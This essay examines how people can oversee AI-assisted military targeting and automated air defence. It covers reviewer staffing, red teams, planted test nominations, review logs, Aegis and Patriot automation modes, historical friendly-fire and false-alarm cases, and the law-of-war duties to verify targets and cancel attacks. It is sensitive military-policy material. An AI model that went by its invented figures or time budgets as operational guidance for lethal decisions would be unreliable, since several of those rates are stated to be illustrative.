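A second reviewer, like a second detector, helps much less if it 's likely to make the same mistakes as the first, for example because both reviewers read the same outdated record. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Becker and colleagues report that experiments disagree on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets, and that double checking may be too expensive even if it does.

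A second target reviewer should therefore start from the coordinates, without opening the target database or seeing the first reviewer's answer. The reviewer could check a fresh image, public maps and local websites. In Minab, the school's website was enough reason to question the target.

Having two reviewers, either of whom can stop a strike, doubles the review time and rejects more sound targets. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of sound targets, the force loses almost 10 percent of them. The arrangement can also fail without anyone noticing if people treat "found nothing" as the second reviewer's agreement. Many clinics, like secret weapons stores, have no website, so "found nothing" has to mean that the second reviewer couldn't check.

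### A team that argues against the target

A red team is an opposing team that looks for reasons why a target may be wrong, unlawful or unwise. It can raise objections that comparing databases would not reveal. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical lawful strike on a senior enemy commander who is also in secret contact with people exploring a ceasefire. According to the article, British doctrine has a legal adviser cover whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser cover whether they should.

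Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions when somebody criticized a plan as devil's advocate than when they received only an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who really disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate. If a team has to argue against every target, its objections may come to seem like a formality. Commanders would have more reason to listen if the team could also say that it had found nothing seriously wrong.

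If three people spend two hours on each target, 1,000 targets take 6,000 hours of work. A team like this makes more sense for a few sensitive strikes, or for challenging a whole class of targets at once, such as every site that nobody has observed for five years.

War on the Rocks suggests having AI do the job by continuously testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This is much cheaper, but the proposal has no test results. An AI critic that reads the same database as the targeting software will rely on the same outdated records. If it objects to nearly everything, officers may learn to ignore it, as clinicians do with drug-safety alerts.

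### A limit on approvals

A limit of six reviews per person per hour guarantees an average of ten minutes per review, but reviewers might also need breaks. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of airport baggage screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by 2 percent at first, then faster as the shift went on. Breaks can restore some of the lost performance.

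People may not use the extra time, though. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. A limit probably works better when combined with a task that fills the time, such as the fact check.

The limit on each officer's reviews should count rejections as well as approvals. Otherwise, officers close to their maximum might reject sound targets just to clear their list. Staff can evade the limit by listing a dozen buildings as one "target", and commanders can waive it in an emergency, when officers are most likely to rush.

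### Planted test cases

Airports already test their baggage screeners during normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these pictures must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88 percent of the inserted pictures.

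Planted cases can also improve attention, because they make targets seem less rare. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. They found 75.6 percent of the unplanted targets when planted cases were included and 68.0 percent when they were not. False alarms did not increase significantly. In another experiment, some students got planted cases with only one of the two letters, and they became no better at finding the other.

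A targeting staff would plant faulty nominations, such as a school recorded as a depot. The experiments suggest that this would make officers better at spotting schools but might not help them spot clinics. The planted nominations would need to include many kinds of error, including ones that look ordinary.

Tests also have to look real. In the airport study, screeners judged that 34 percent of the planted images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for signs of a test instead of weapons. Target reviewers could also start looking for signs of a test if every planted school came from one old set of pictures.

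A few tests can't reliably measure how well one person catches errors. An officer who catches 80 percent of errors has about a one-in-five chance of catching at least 18 out of 20, which would suggest a rate of 90 percent or more. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results over many cases and using a large, representative image library.

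Planting test cases equal to 5 percent of 1,000 nominations would add 50 reviews, or more than eight hours of work at ten minutes each. The system also needs a technical barrier that stops approved test cases from reaching a weapon, because officers will approve some of them.

### Logs of time and evidence

Software can record how long each case was open, which images the officer looked at, what the officer decided and whether anyone resubmitted a rejected target. These records require few resources and can reveal an officer who never refuses. If 2 percent of nominations are wrong and an attentive officer catches half of those, they should refuse about five in 500. The chance that such an officer would refuse none is less than 1 percent, so 500 approvals without a refusal warrant a closer look.

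Changes in the rejection rate over time are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists rejected 30 percent of the lung clots flagged by an AI in the first year and 12 percent in the second. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking. To find out, someone would have to establish which flags were correct.

Logs also help investigators after a mistake. The review of the mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, cited in War on the Rocks, reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon could not determine whether AI played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq, a question that log entries could have settled.

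Officers who know the minimum time can leave a file open while they do something else, so an open file doesn't prove that anyone read it. Recording people also may not make them much more alert to rare errors. In a study cited by Becker and colleagues, filming people improved their searching overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. If superiors use the logs to pick out slow officers, logging penalizes delay. An inspector outside the chain of command could hold the logs instead.

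### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers who must be at work is the number of nominations per hour, multiplied by the minutes each review takes, divided by 60. The 18th Airborne Corps's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour gives these figures:

| Review of each nomination | Reviewers working without pause | If they are busy 80% of the time | Three shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
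| 45 seconds | 12.5 | 16 | 47 |
| Ten minutes | 167 | 208 | 625 |
| Two independent reviews of ten minutes | 333 | 417 | 1,250 |

The third column is more realistic because people who are busy every minute can't clear a queue. None of the figures includes leave, illness or training.

A staff of 1,250 is more than 60 times the size of the corps's 20-person targeting cell, but smaller than the cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A force that automated the preparation could in principle train some of the staff no longer needed for that work to do the checking, but its overall reduction in staff would then be much smaller.

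At the reported pace of the war with Iran, the numbers are much smaller. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, but that is true only if the decisions happen one after another. A thousand strikes a day is about 42 an hour. Giving each target two independent ten-minute reviews would take 14 people working at once, or about 52 over three shifts with some slack. If staff had to review three nominations for every strike, they would need about 156 people. Commanders would still make the final decision, but they could have two finished reviews in front of them.

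Suppose a force has 50 reviewers at work and receives 1,000 nominations an hour, ten of them wrong. A 45-second look catches 20 percent of the wrong ones, and two ten-minute reviews catch 80 percent. These rates are invented, but they show what each choice costs:

| Choice | Nominations handled per hour | Wrong targets approved per hour | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
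| Add 283 reviewers | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower the pace | 150 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Glance at all and review 112 in depth, including half of the wrong ones | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Glance at all and review 112 at random in depth | 1,000 | 7 | 7 |

Adding staff maintains both the pace and the quality of review, but a force can't train 283 competent reviewers in the week before a war. If it hires people who can't read the images, it will need the staffing in the first row and still make the errors in the last row.

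Reviewing fewer targets in depth requires the fewest resources, but its benefits are the easiest to overestimate. It works only if staff can tell which nominations need close review, and an outdated record may look sound. Selecting targets by how serious a mistake would be is safer than selecting them by how doubtful they seem. For example, every building in a populated area could get the full review, even when the software assigns it a high confidence score.

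Lowering the pace cuts output by 85 percent in this example. The slower pace may mean losing a launcher that is about to move. For a building that will still be there next week, it mostly means delay, and staff can do much of the review before a war begins.

### Redesigning oversight or slowing down

A War on the Rocks article argues that Western forces can't use AI at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight. Review procedures were designed for people reaching conclusions at human speed, and staff who follow them at the new pace may end up rubber-stamping. The article recommends that governments decide now which judgments stay human, and that they use AI to find precedents, flag allies' concerns and challenge recommendations. It predicts that this will require more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with today.

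The article acknowledges that AI can determine which options a commander ever sees, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saves. The article treats both problems as design requirements. This is reasonable for tools that find a missing date or a conflicting map, but less convincing for a tool that has to assess whether a strike is wise, because officers would then need to check the tool's own assessment.

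One reply is that people can choose to work more slowly than machines allow. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the US Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the question is "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". A commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day has chosen that number, and could order 400 instead if the staff can properly review only that many.

Corn's words "can afford not to" leave room for the reply that an enemy may not slow down. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that if adversaries let machines decide, human review becomes both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage. Its main evidence comes from cyber operations. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first observed use in an attack fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. A defender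 who needs a week to approve a repair will often be too late.

The comparison with air strikes is weaker, and The Cipher Brief itself calls lethal decisions the harder case. An enemy's fast software can shorten the time a ship has to stop a missile, but not the time available to check a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. Planners may still want to hit many buildings at once, because people could flee and weapons could be moved after the first bombs fall. That is a good reason to finish the reviews before the first strike, or to begin with the targets that have passed review.

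## What can a person control when there are only seconds?

A ship's crew can't review a missile before the enemy fires it. Once their radar detects the missile, its speed and distance determine how long they have to decide.

### The time budget

Suppose a radar detects a missile at distance *D*, the missile approaches at speed *v*, and the ship's interceptor has to hit it no closer than distance *d*. If the interceptor needs *f* seconds to get there, the crew has

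time for judgment = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *f*

A weapon that flies just above the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is roughly 25 kilometres away. Suppose the interceptor has to hit it at least 5 kilometres from the ship and flies at 800 metres a second, so that it needs about 6 seconds. With typical public figures for speed, the crew has this long:

| Incoming weapon | Speed | Time for judgment |
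|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 180 km/h | 6 minutes 34 seconds |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 1,080 km/h | 60 seconds |
| Supersonic cruise missile | 2,880 km/h | 19 seconds |

In practice the crew has less time, because the software needs several seconds to form a track. The crew also wants time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. If noticing the miss and firing again takes 10 seconds, the first interceptor has to reach the target almost 10 kilometres out, which cuts the 60 seconds to 38.

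Earlier detection helps most. A radar aircraft overhead that detects the subsonic missile at 150 kilometres gives the crew nearly eight minutes instead of one.

A mass attack leaves less time for each track. If 12 subsonic missiles appear together and one officer approves every shot, the officer has five seconds for each. If they appear ten seconds apart and each approval takes 15 seconds, the officer falls five seconds further behind with every missile, and the tenth approval is the last to come in time. Drones are slower, but 40 appearing at once still leave the officer only about ten seconds for each.

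The officer could approve the whole group at once. But if a friendly jet is flying home among the missiles, that approval covers the jet too.

### From approving each shot to automatic fire

Air defence crews can choose how much of the work the software does. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings of the US Navy's Aegis system in his 2018 book *Army of None*:

| Aegis setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
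|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and calculates | Carries out most steps up to the launch |
| Semi-automatic | Carries out some of the steps | Directs the engagement and fires |
| Auto SM | Prepares most of the engagement | Has to act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever meets rules the crew set earlier | Can stop it |

Auto-Special is the only mode in which a missile can launch without a person approving that shot, and even then the crew can turn a key that blocks the launch. The US Army's Patriot system offers a simpler choice between an automatic mode and a semi-automatic mode in which an operator approves each engagement.

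Designers can also give the operator a veto with a time limit. Suppose the software will fire at each of 12 objects after ten seconds unless someone objects, and an operator needs five seconds to check one. The operator checks two, and the software fires at the other ten without a check. If the same operator had to approve each shot, those ten would get through. The operator knows equally little about the ten objects in both cases, so whoever chose the mode has already decided whether the mistakes will be firing at harmless objects or letting threats through.

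### Setting limits in advance

In bounded delegation, a person decides beforehand what a system may fire at, where, for how long and how many times. Aegis crews do this by writing rules for the software. A captain might allow it to engage objects that approach from the east within 20 kilometres, below 100 metres and at more than 700 km/h. The permission could last 30 minutes and cover eight shots.

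The captain can spend an hour on this rule, with airline timetables and a lawyer's advice at hand, and so still judges what else might be in that airspace and how much risk to accept. But nobody identifies the particular object any more or is likely to notice something the rule's author didn't foresee, such as a damaged friendly jet coming home low and fast from the wrong direction.

Software can enforce some limits better than others. It can follow a clock and count missiles almost perfectly, but how well it enforces a limit on the type of target depends on how well it classifies targets. A limit on shots can't prevent the first mistake, though it can stop the system from repeating it many times. Once the limit is reached, the system also can't fire at another real missile until somebody approves.

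The invented rule would have stopped the *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying at about 4,100 metres. It would also have stopped the ship from firing at a fighter attacking from that height.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

The *Vincennes* had more time than a ship under attack by a cruise missile. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the cruiser's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes and five seconds later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire.

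Rogers had only part of that time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, calculated that Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's work, thought the real decision took less than a minute. Rogers was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of his guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell to the control room floor.

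The ship's tapes let investigators compare the data with what the crew believed:

| | Recorded data | What crew members believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Identification signal | A code that civil and military aircraft both use | A military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
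| Route | Inside the air corridor, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre line | Unusual for an airliner, and turning towards a US frigate |
| Radar signals from the aircraft | None | None, which would fit an F-14 with its radar off |

The wrong identity probably came from a setting on one console. IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds the console stayed set to pick up replies from around the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the F-14 code. The operator assigned that code to the airliner, and the crew then treated the airliner as an F-14.

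The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. They began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The petty officer who made most of them had a screen that would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had misread it or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Medical experts thought that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

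A change in track number may also have contributed. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, but the frigate *Sides* numbered it 4131, and the data link kept the frigate's number. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 nautical miles away. Cox (2018) says in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the Navy, that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly jet.

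Fogarty wrote that no track crossover had occurred, since no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That doesn't rule out confusion over the reuse of 4474. The ship's data showed the distant jet at 448 knots, which fits Cox's account. But a swapped number can't easily explain errors by operators who had selected the right aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a study of the confusion over altitude, treats the swap as one possible explanation.

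Time pressure only partly explains the disaster. Crist noted that the officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have seen the climb by glancing at his screen. Instead, he passed on the shouted reports. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied in effect that the correct altitude would probably not have settled whether the aircraft was a threat, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data.

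Requiring approval for each shot did not prevent the error either. One sailor pressed a button more than 20 times in about two minutes to request a guidance radar for the missile. The software rejected the requests because an officer had not completed the authorization, and that officer then pressed several wrong buttons. After Rogers turned the firing key, the launch took another 17 seconds. These steps established that the crew meant to fire, but none required anyone to check the aircraft's altitude.

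Two people came close to correcting the mistake. An officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. The captain of the *Sides* judged from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of radar signals that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't say so because he assumed the more advanced *Vincennes* had better information.

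All 290 people on the airliner died. Crowe first gave the public the crew's version, that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted him on both points. The large screens on the *Vincennes* could not show altitude, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defense secretary promised to modify the displays.

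### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Fox News reported that another American fighter attacked a Patriot's radar after the Patriot had mistakenly tracked it.

The batteries' job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for Iraq. The Tornado didn't answer the IFF query, probably because its IFF equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether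 to fire.

The software misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If identification friend or foe (IFF) had failed on only 1 percent of those sorties, 410 friendly flights would have failed to answer, compared with nine enemy missiles. An aircraft's failure to answer was therefore poor evidence that it was hostile. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly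 aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could bring some down.

The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also judged missile defence in that war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage. Eight of the engagements certainly succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Requiring an extra approval might have reduced that success, and it wouldn't necessarily have saved the aircraft. Batteries had weak links to other radars, so an operator who hesitated had little other data to consult.

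### The Soviet false alarm, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where the Soviet Union received data from early-warning satellites designed to detect the heat of rocket engines. The computer reported one launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

Staff who checked the satellites' pictures could not see any missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the attack, and Petrov thought a real one would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the system was new, and he distrusted it. Within a few minutes he reported a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

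No official Soviet report appears to be public, so this account depends largely on interviews Petrov gave years later. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that his decision had been a guess and that he had been about 50 percent sure.

The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than popular accounts suggest. Radar can't detect a missile below the horizon, so real missiles wouldn't have appeared on it for several minutes. The small number of missiles reported was probably a better reason for doubt, but it depended on a theory of how the United States would attack, and Soviet leaders also feared a small surprise strike against themselves.

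Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and he did not decide alone whether there would be a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that neither country would have based a nuclear decision on a single system. That may be true, but his report still mattered because his superiors would otherwise have received a confident warning of attack less than a month after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner.

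### Two kinds of sensor

The 1983 alarm is a good argument for requiring two sensors that work on different physical principles before any irreversible action. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a moving radar echo.

Suppose an infrared system and a radar system each give one ten-minute false warning a year. If their errors are independent, the two would give false warnings at the same time about once every 26,000 years. This estimate, like the value of any second check, depends on the two not sharing a cause of error.

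A second sensor also has to be able to test whether the object is hostile, not just whether it exists. In January 1995, Russian radars tracked a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from a submarine. An infrared sensor in the right place would have confirmed only that the rocket was real. Flight 655 was real too, and the useful comparison there was between the spoken reports of the ship's crew and two independent measurements of altitude, from the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder, which both showed a climb.

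A missing reply shouldn't count as the second confirmation. The airliner didn't answer radio warnings and the Tornado didn't answer IFF queries, and the crews that fired on them treated the silence as a sign of attack. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the emergency frequency.

When the sensors disagree, the safe default depends on what a mistaken shot could hit. For nuclear retaliation, which several states have promised to leave to humans, the safe default is to wait. A ship in an empty sea can reasonably fire, since shooting at a reflection only wastes a missile. Near an airport, it is safer for the crew to hold fire while trying another sensor, and to use jamming or decoys, which won't kill passengers if the crew is wrong.

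Forces can also prepare before a crisis so that they have more time to decide during one. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so its leaders don't have to launch on a warning that may be false. An air force that spreads its aircraft over many bases loses less to any one missile and has less reason to shoot at every doubtful track. An extra 20 nautical miles between the *Vincennes* and the airport would have given the crew about three more minutes at Flight 655's speed. The Defense Science Board recommended a simpler measure, safe corridors for returning aircraft.

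### When waiting is fatal

But a crew that waits for more evidence may die. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The frigate hadn't fired at the jet. Afterwards, the Navy made clear to commanders that they didn't have to let an enemy shoot first. Rogers decided to fire about 14 months after the attack, and Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the reasons for his decision.

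A crude calculation shows that the more damage a ship can survive, the surer its captain should be before firing. Suppose the contact was either an airliner with 290 people aboard or a fighter that would certainly hit the ship. If Rogers expected to lose 37 sailors, as on the *Stark*, firing would save lives on average only if he was more than 89 percent sure that it was a fighter. If he expected to lose a crew of about 360, the threshold would drop to 45 percent. Stronger ships and better last-minute defences therefore let a captain hold fire even when an attack is more likely.

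The objection is much weaker for an attack on a building, where the commander usually chooses the hour of the strike. Attacking a building also requires different evidence from intercepting a missile. Radar can measure the speed and height of a missile, which has nobody aboard, but no sensor can directly measure whether a building is a school. A rule that let software strike any suspected weapons store in a certain area for 30 minutes would delegate the judgment that protects the people inside. Success with automatic missile defence is therefore weak evidence that automatic attacks on buildings would be safe.

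### Drone attacks and friendly fire in 2025 and 2026

People defending against drones may have several minutes to judge each one, but attackers can send hundreds. Ukraine said Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in one night in September 2025. Friendly aircraft often fly through the same airspace, and two recent cases show how easily defenders can shoot at them.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was helping defend an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew mistook two returning American F/A-18s for cruise missiles. They shot down one, whose aviators ejected, and a missile passed just behind the other.

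TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. IFF would have identified the jets, but it wasn't working, and the people on watch didn't know that. The data link had been failing for weeks. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. The ship had several kinds of sensor, but most were impaired at once. A display clearly showing which sensors had failed might have helped the crew more than another source of data.

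The case is also evidence against relying on a veto. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The second jet was about a minute behind the first. Others called for a ceasefire, but TWZ reports that the crew ignored or didn't hear them.

The Navy concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain. It found the IFF problem on other ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so better software would have solved only part of the problem.

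In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait as Iranian drones entered its airspace. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at them by mistake, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also attributes the losses to Kuwaiti friendly fire. All the crews survived. If the official is right, a person fired each missile, so requiring human approval would not have prevented the shootdowns. The defenders also had a strong reason not to wait, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait the day before.

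Some newer defences could make waiting less dangerous. In 2025 Ukraine greatly expanded its use of small interceptor drones. Many carry a camera, so the pilot sees the target before impact and can turn away from a friendly aircraft. The camera also gives the defender a sensor other than radar. This protection weakens if software takes over the last part of the flight and nobody watches the camera feed.

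High-power microwave weapons could let one officer make a single decision about a whole swarm of drones instead of deciding on each drone separately. The American company Epirus said in August 2025 that one pulse from its weapon had disabled 49 drones in a demonstration. But a pulse can also disable friendly drones in the beam, and such weapons have a short range. If a crew waits until the drones are two kilometres away, it has several more minutes to identify them, but only about 40 seconds to try something else if the weapon fails.

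## What do law and military policy require of the person who decides?

The law of war gives everyone who decides the same duties. It requires whatever checking is feasible, so a planner with weeks to choose a building has to do far more of it than a captain with a minute to stop a missile. There are no separate rules for decisions that AI has prepared. Lyngaas reports that commanders are responsible for lethal targeting decisions, but that the law doesn't explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI.

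### Verification, doubt and cancellation

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The duty therefore covers the staff who prepare a strike as well as the commander who approves it. Commanders who attack from a distance usually depend on intelligence from others but must still assess its reliability, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

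Under Article 50, if it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52 applies the same rule to buildings that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools, when it is doubtful whether the enemy is using them for military action.

Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This duty continues after approval, as long as someone can still stop the weapon. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes three missiles hitting the school compound in Minab in succession, and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. If staff had programmed all three in advance and nobody was watching, the duty to cancel could have done little to protect the children who survived the first explosion.

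The treaty doesn't define doubt as a percentage. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that it would apply the presumption only where "substantial doubt" remained after an assessment. A fixed percentage would be hard to defend. If the threshold were 95 percent and staff were exactly that sure of every target, a list of 1,000 would contain about 50 mistakes. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the certainty required should depend on the stakes, including the value of the target and the harm if the attacker is wrong. That is sensible, but the commander still has to decide how sure to be.

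The rule on doubt also protects people only if somebody has a doubt. If software merges two contradictory reports into a single label, such as "naval facility", and doesn't show the conflict, the officer who reads it has no reason to apply the presumption in favour of civilians. The duty to verify is then the only protection left, because it requires staff to look for reasons to doubt the label.

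### Who has to follow these rules

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not, so it did not bind them in the 2026 war. They were still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and which applies whether or not a state has signed a particular treaty. Just Security and Völkerrechtsblog treat the duty to verify as customary law, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) does the same for the duty to cancel.

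The presumption of civilian status is less settled. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the revised manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. An outdated database entry that lists a school as a military objective is also information, so the American wording gives the school much less protection if staff can rely on the entry without checking it.

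Defenders must also take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians, and Boothby (2026) writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that an inquiry may find that Iran failed to do so. Placing a school beside a naval base put the children at risk. But a breach by the defender does not release the attacker from the duty to verify.

### Can a backlog lower the standard?

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which include the time, information and technical means available. A hurried force could therefore argue in its defence that, with hundreds of targets waiting, an officer could feasibly spend only 45 seconds checking each one.

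The defence is good when the enemy sets the pace, but much weaker when the attacker has chosen both the date and the number of targets, because the attacker can then leave an unverified building off the first day's list. Postponing a strike is a precaution, and it is feasible unless the delay brings a real military disadvantage. Losing surprise can be such a disadvantage. The need for surprise might justify hitting a naval base on the first morning of a war, but it can't excuse failing to look at a recent satellite picture, since looking doesn't warn the enemy.

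The lawyer Marko Milanovic, cited in Völkerrechtsblog, argues that it is hard to believe the military could not identify the school when journalists did so from public sources. Even a small team could have made a basic check of the military's whole list of more than 1,000 targets in a few days, although the journalists had the advantage of knowing which building to look up.

The backlog had also been growing for years. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts routinely warned their superiors about records that had gone years without review, and that the leadership considered the delays acceptable. Staff had fully developed only a small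 fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran.

This is one man's account, and the workload he describes could have been manageable. If there were 200,000 sites, checking each for half an hour every four years would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time analysts. Full revalidation takes much longer, but a short check for signs of a school is better than none.

International practice gives some support for counting this earlier neglect. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further and argues that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt staff to verify them, so failing to configure these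 functions would itself be a breach. This argument depends on which functions existed at the time. Palantir reportedly added its check for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike, although staff could have sorted the records by date without it.

Courts and investigators compare a commander's conduct with that of a reasonable commander. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if thousands of fast, AI-assisted strikes become normal, less checking may gradually start to look reasonable, although they stress that the commander's duties remain.

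No court seems to have ruled on whether a self-imposed pace counts as a circumstance that limits what is feasible. A strong reason not to let it excuse the state is that the force with the fewest reviewers and the longest target list would then have the lightest duties. For the same reason, a government that dismisses its reviewers can't fairly argue that it had nobody to do the reviews. The Pentagon had reportedly cut most of its civilian-harm staff, and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs writes in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026) that Hegseth weakened or sidelined efforts to reduce civilian harm.

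According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. More checking is evidently feasible now, though that doesn't prove the same tools were ready in February.

### When is a mistake a crime?

An officer on duty can't hire more analysts or rebuild a database, so a state may have broken the law even if nobody in the approval chain committed a crime.

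Just Security considers the failure to check current intelligence at Minab a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful, so the main question under its approach is whether the belief was reasonable. Lawfare argues that calling the strike a mistake does not excuse it if US forces failed to take necessary measures, such as keeping lists of protected sites up to date.

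Proving a war crime requires more. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge, and Just Security wrote in March 2026 that a database error would fall well short of that. Human Rights Watch uses a broader test that includes recklessness, the conscious taking of a risk. The difference matters because the reported warnings that the target list was out of date apparently didn't mention the school, which makes them better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge.

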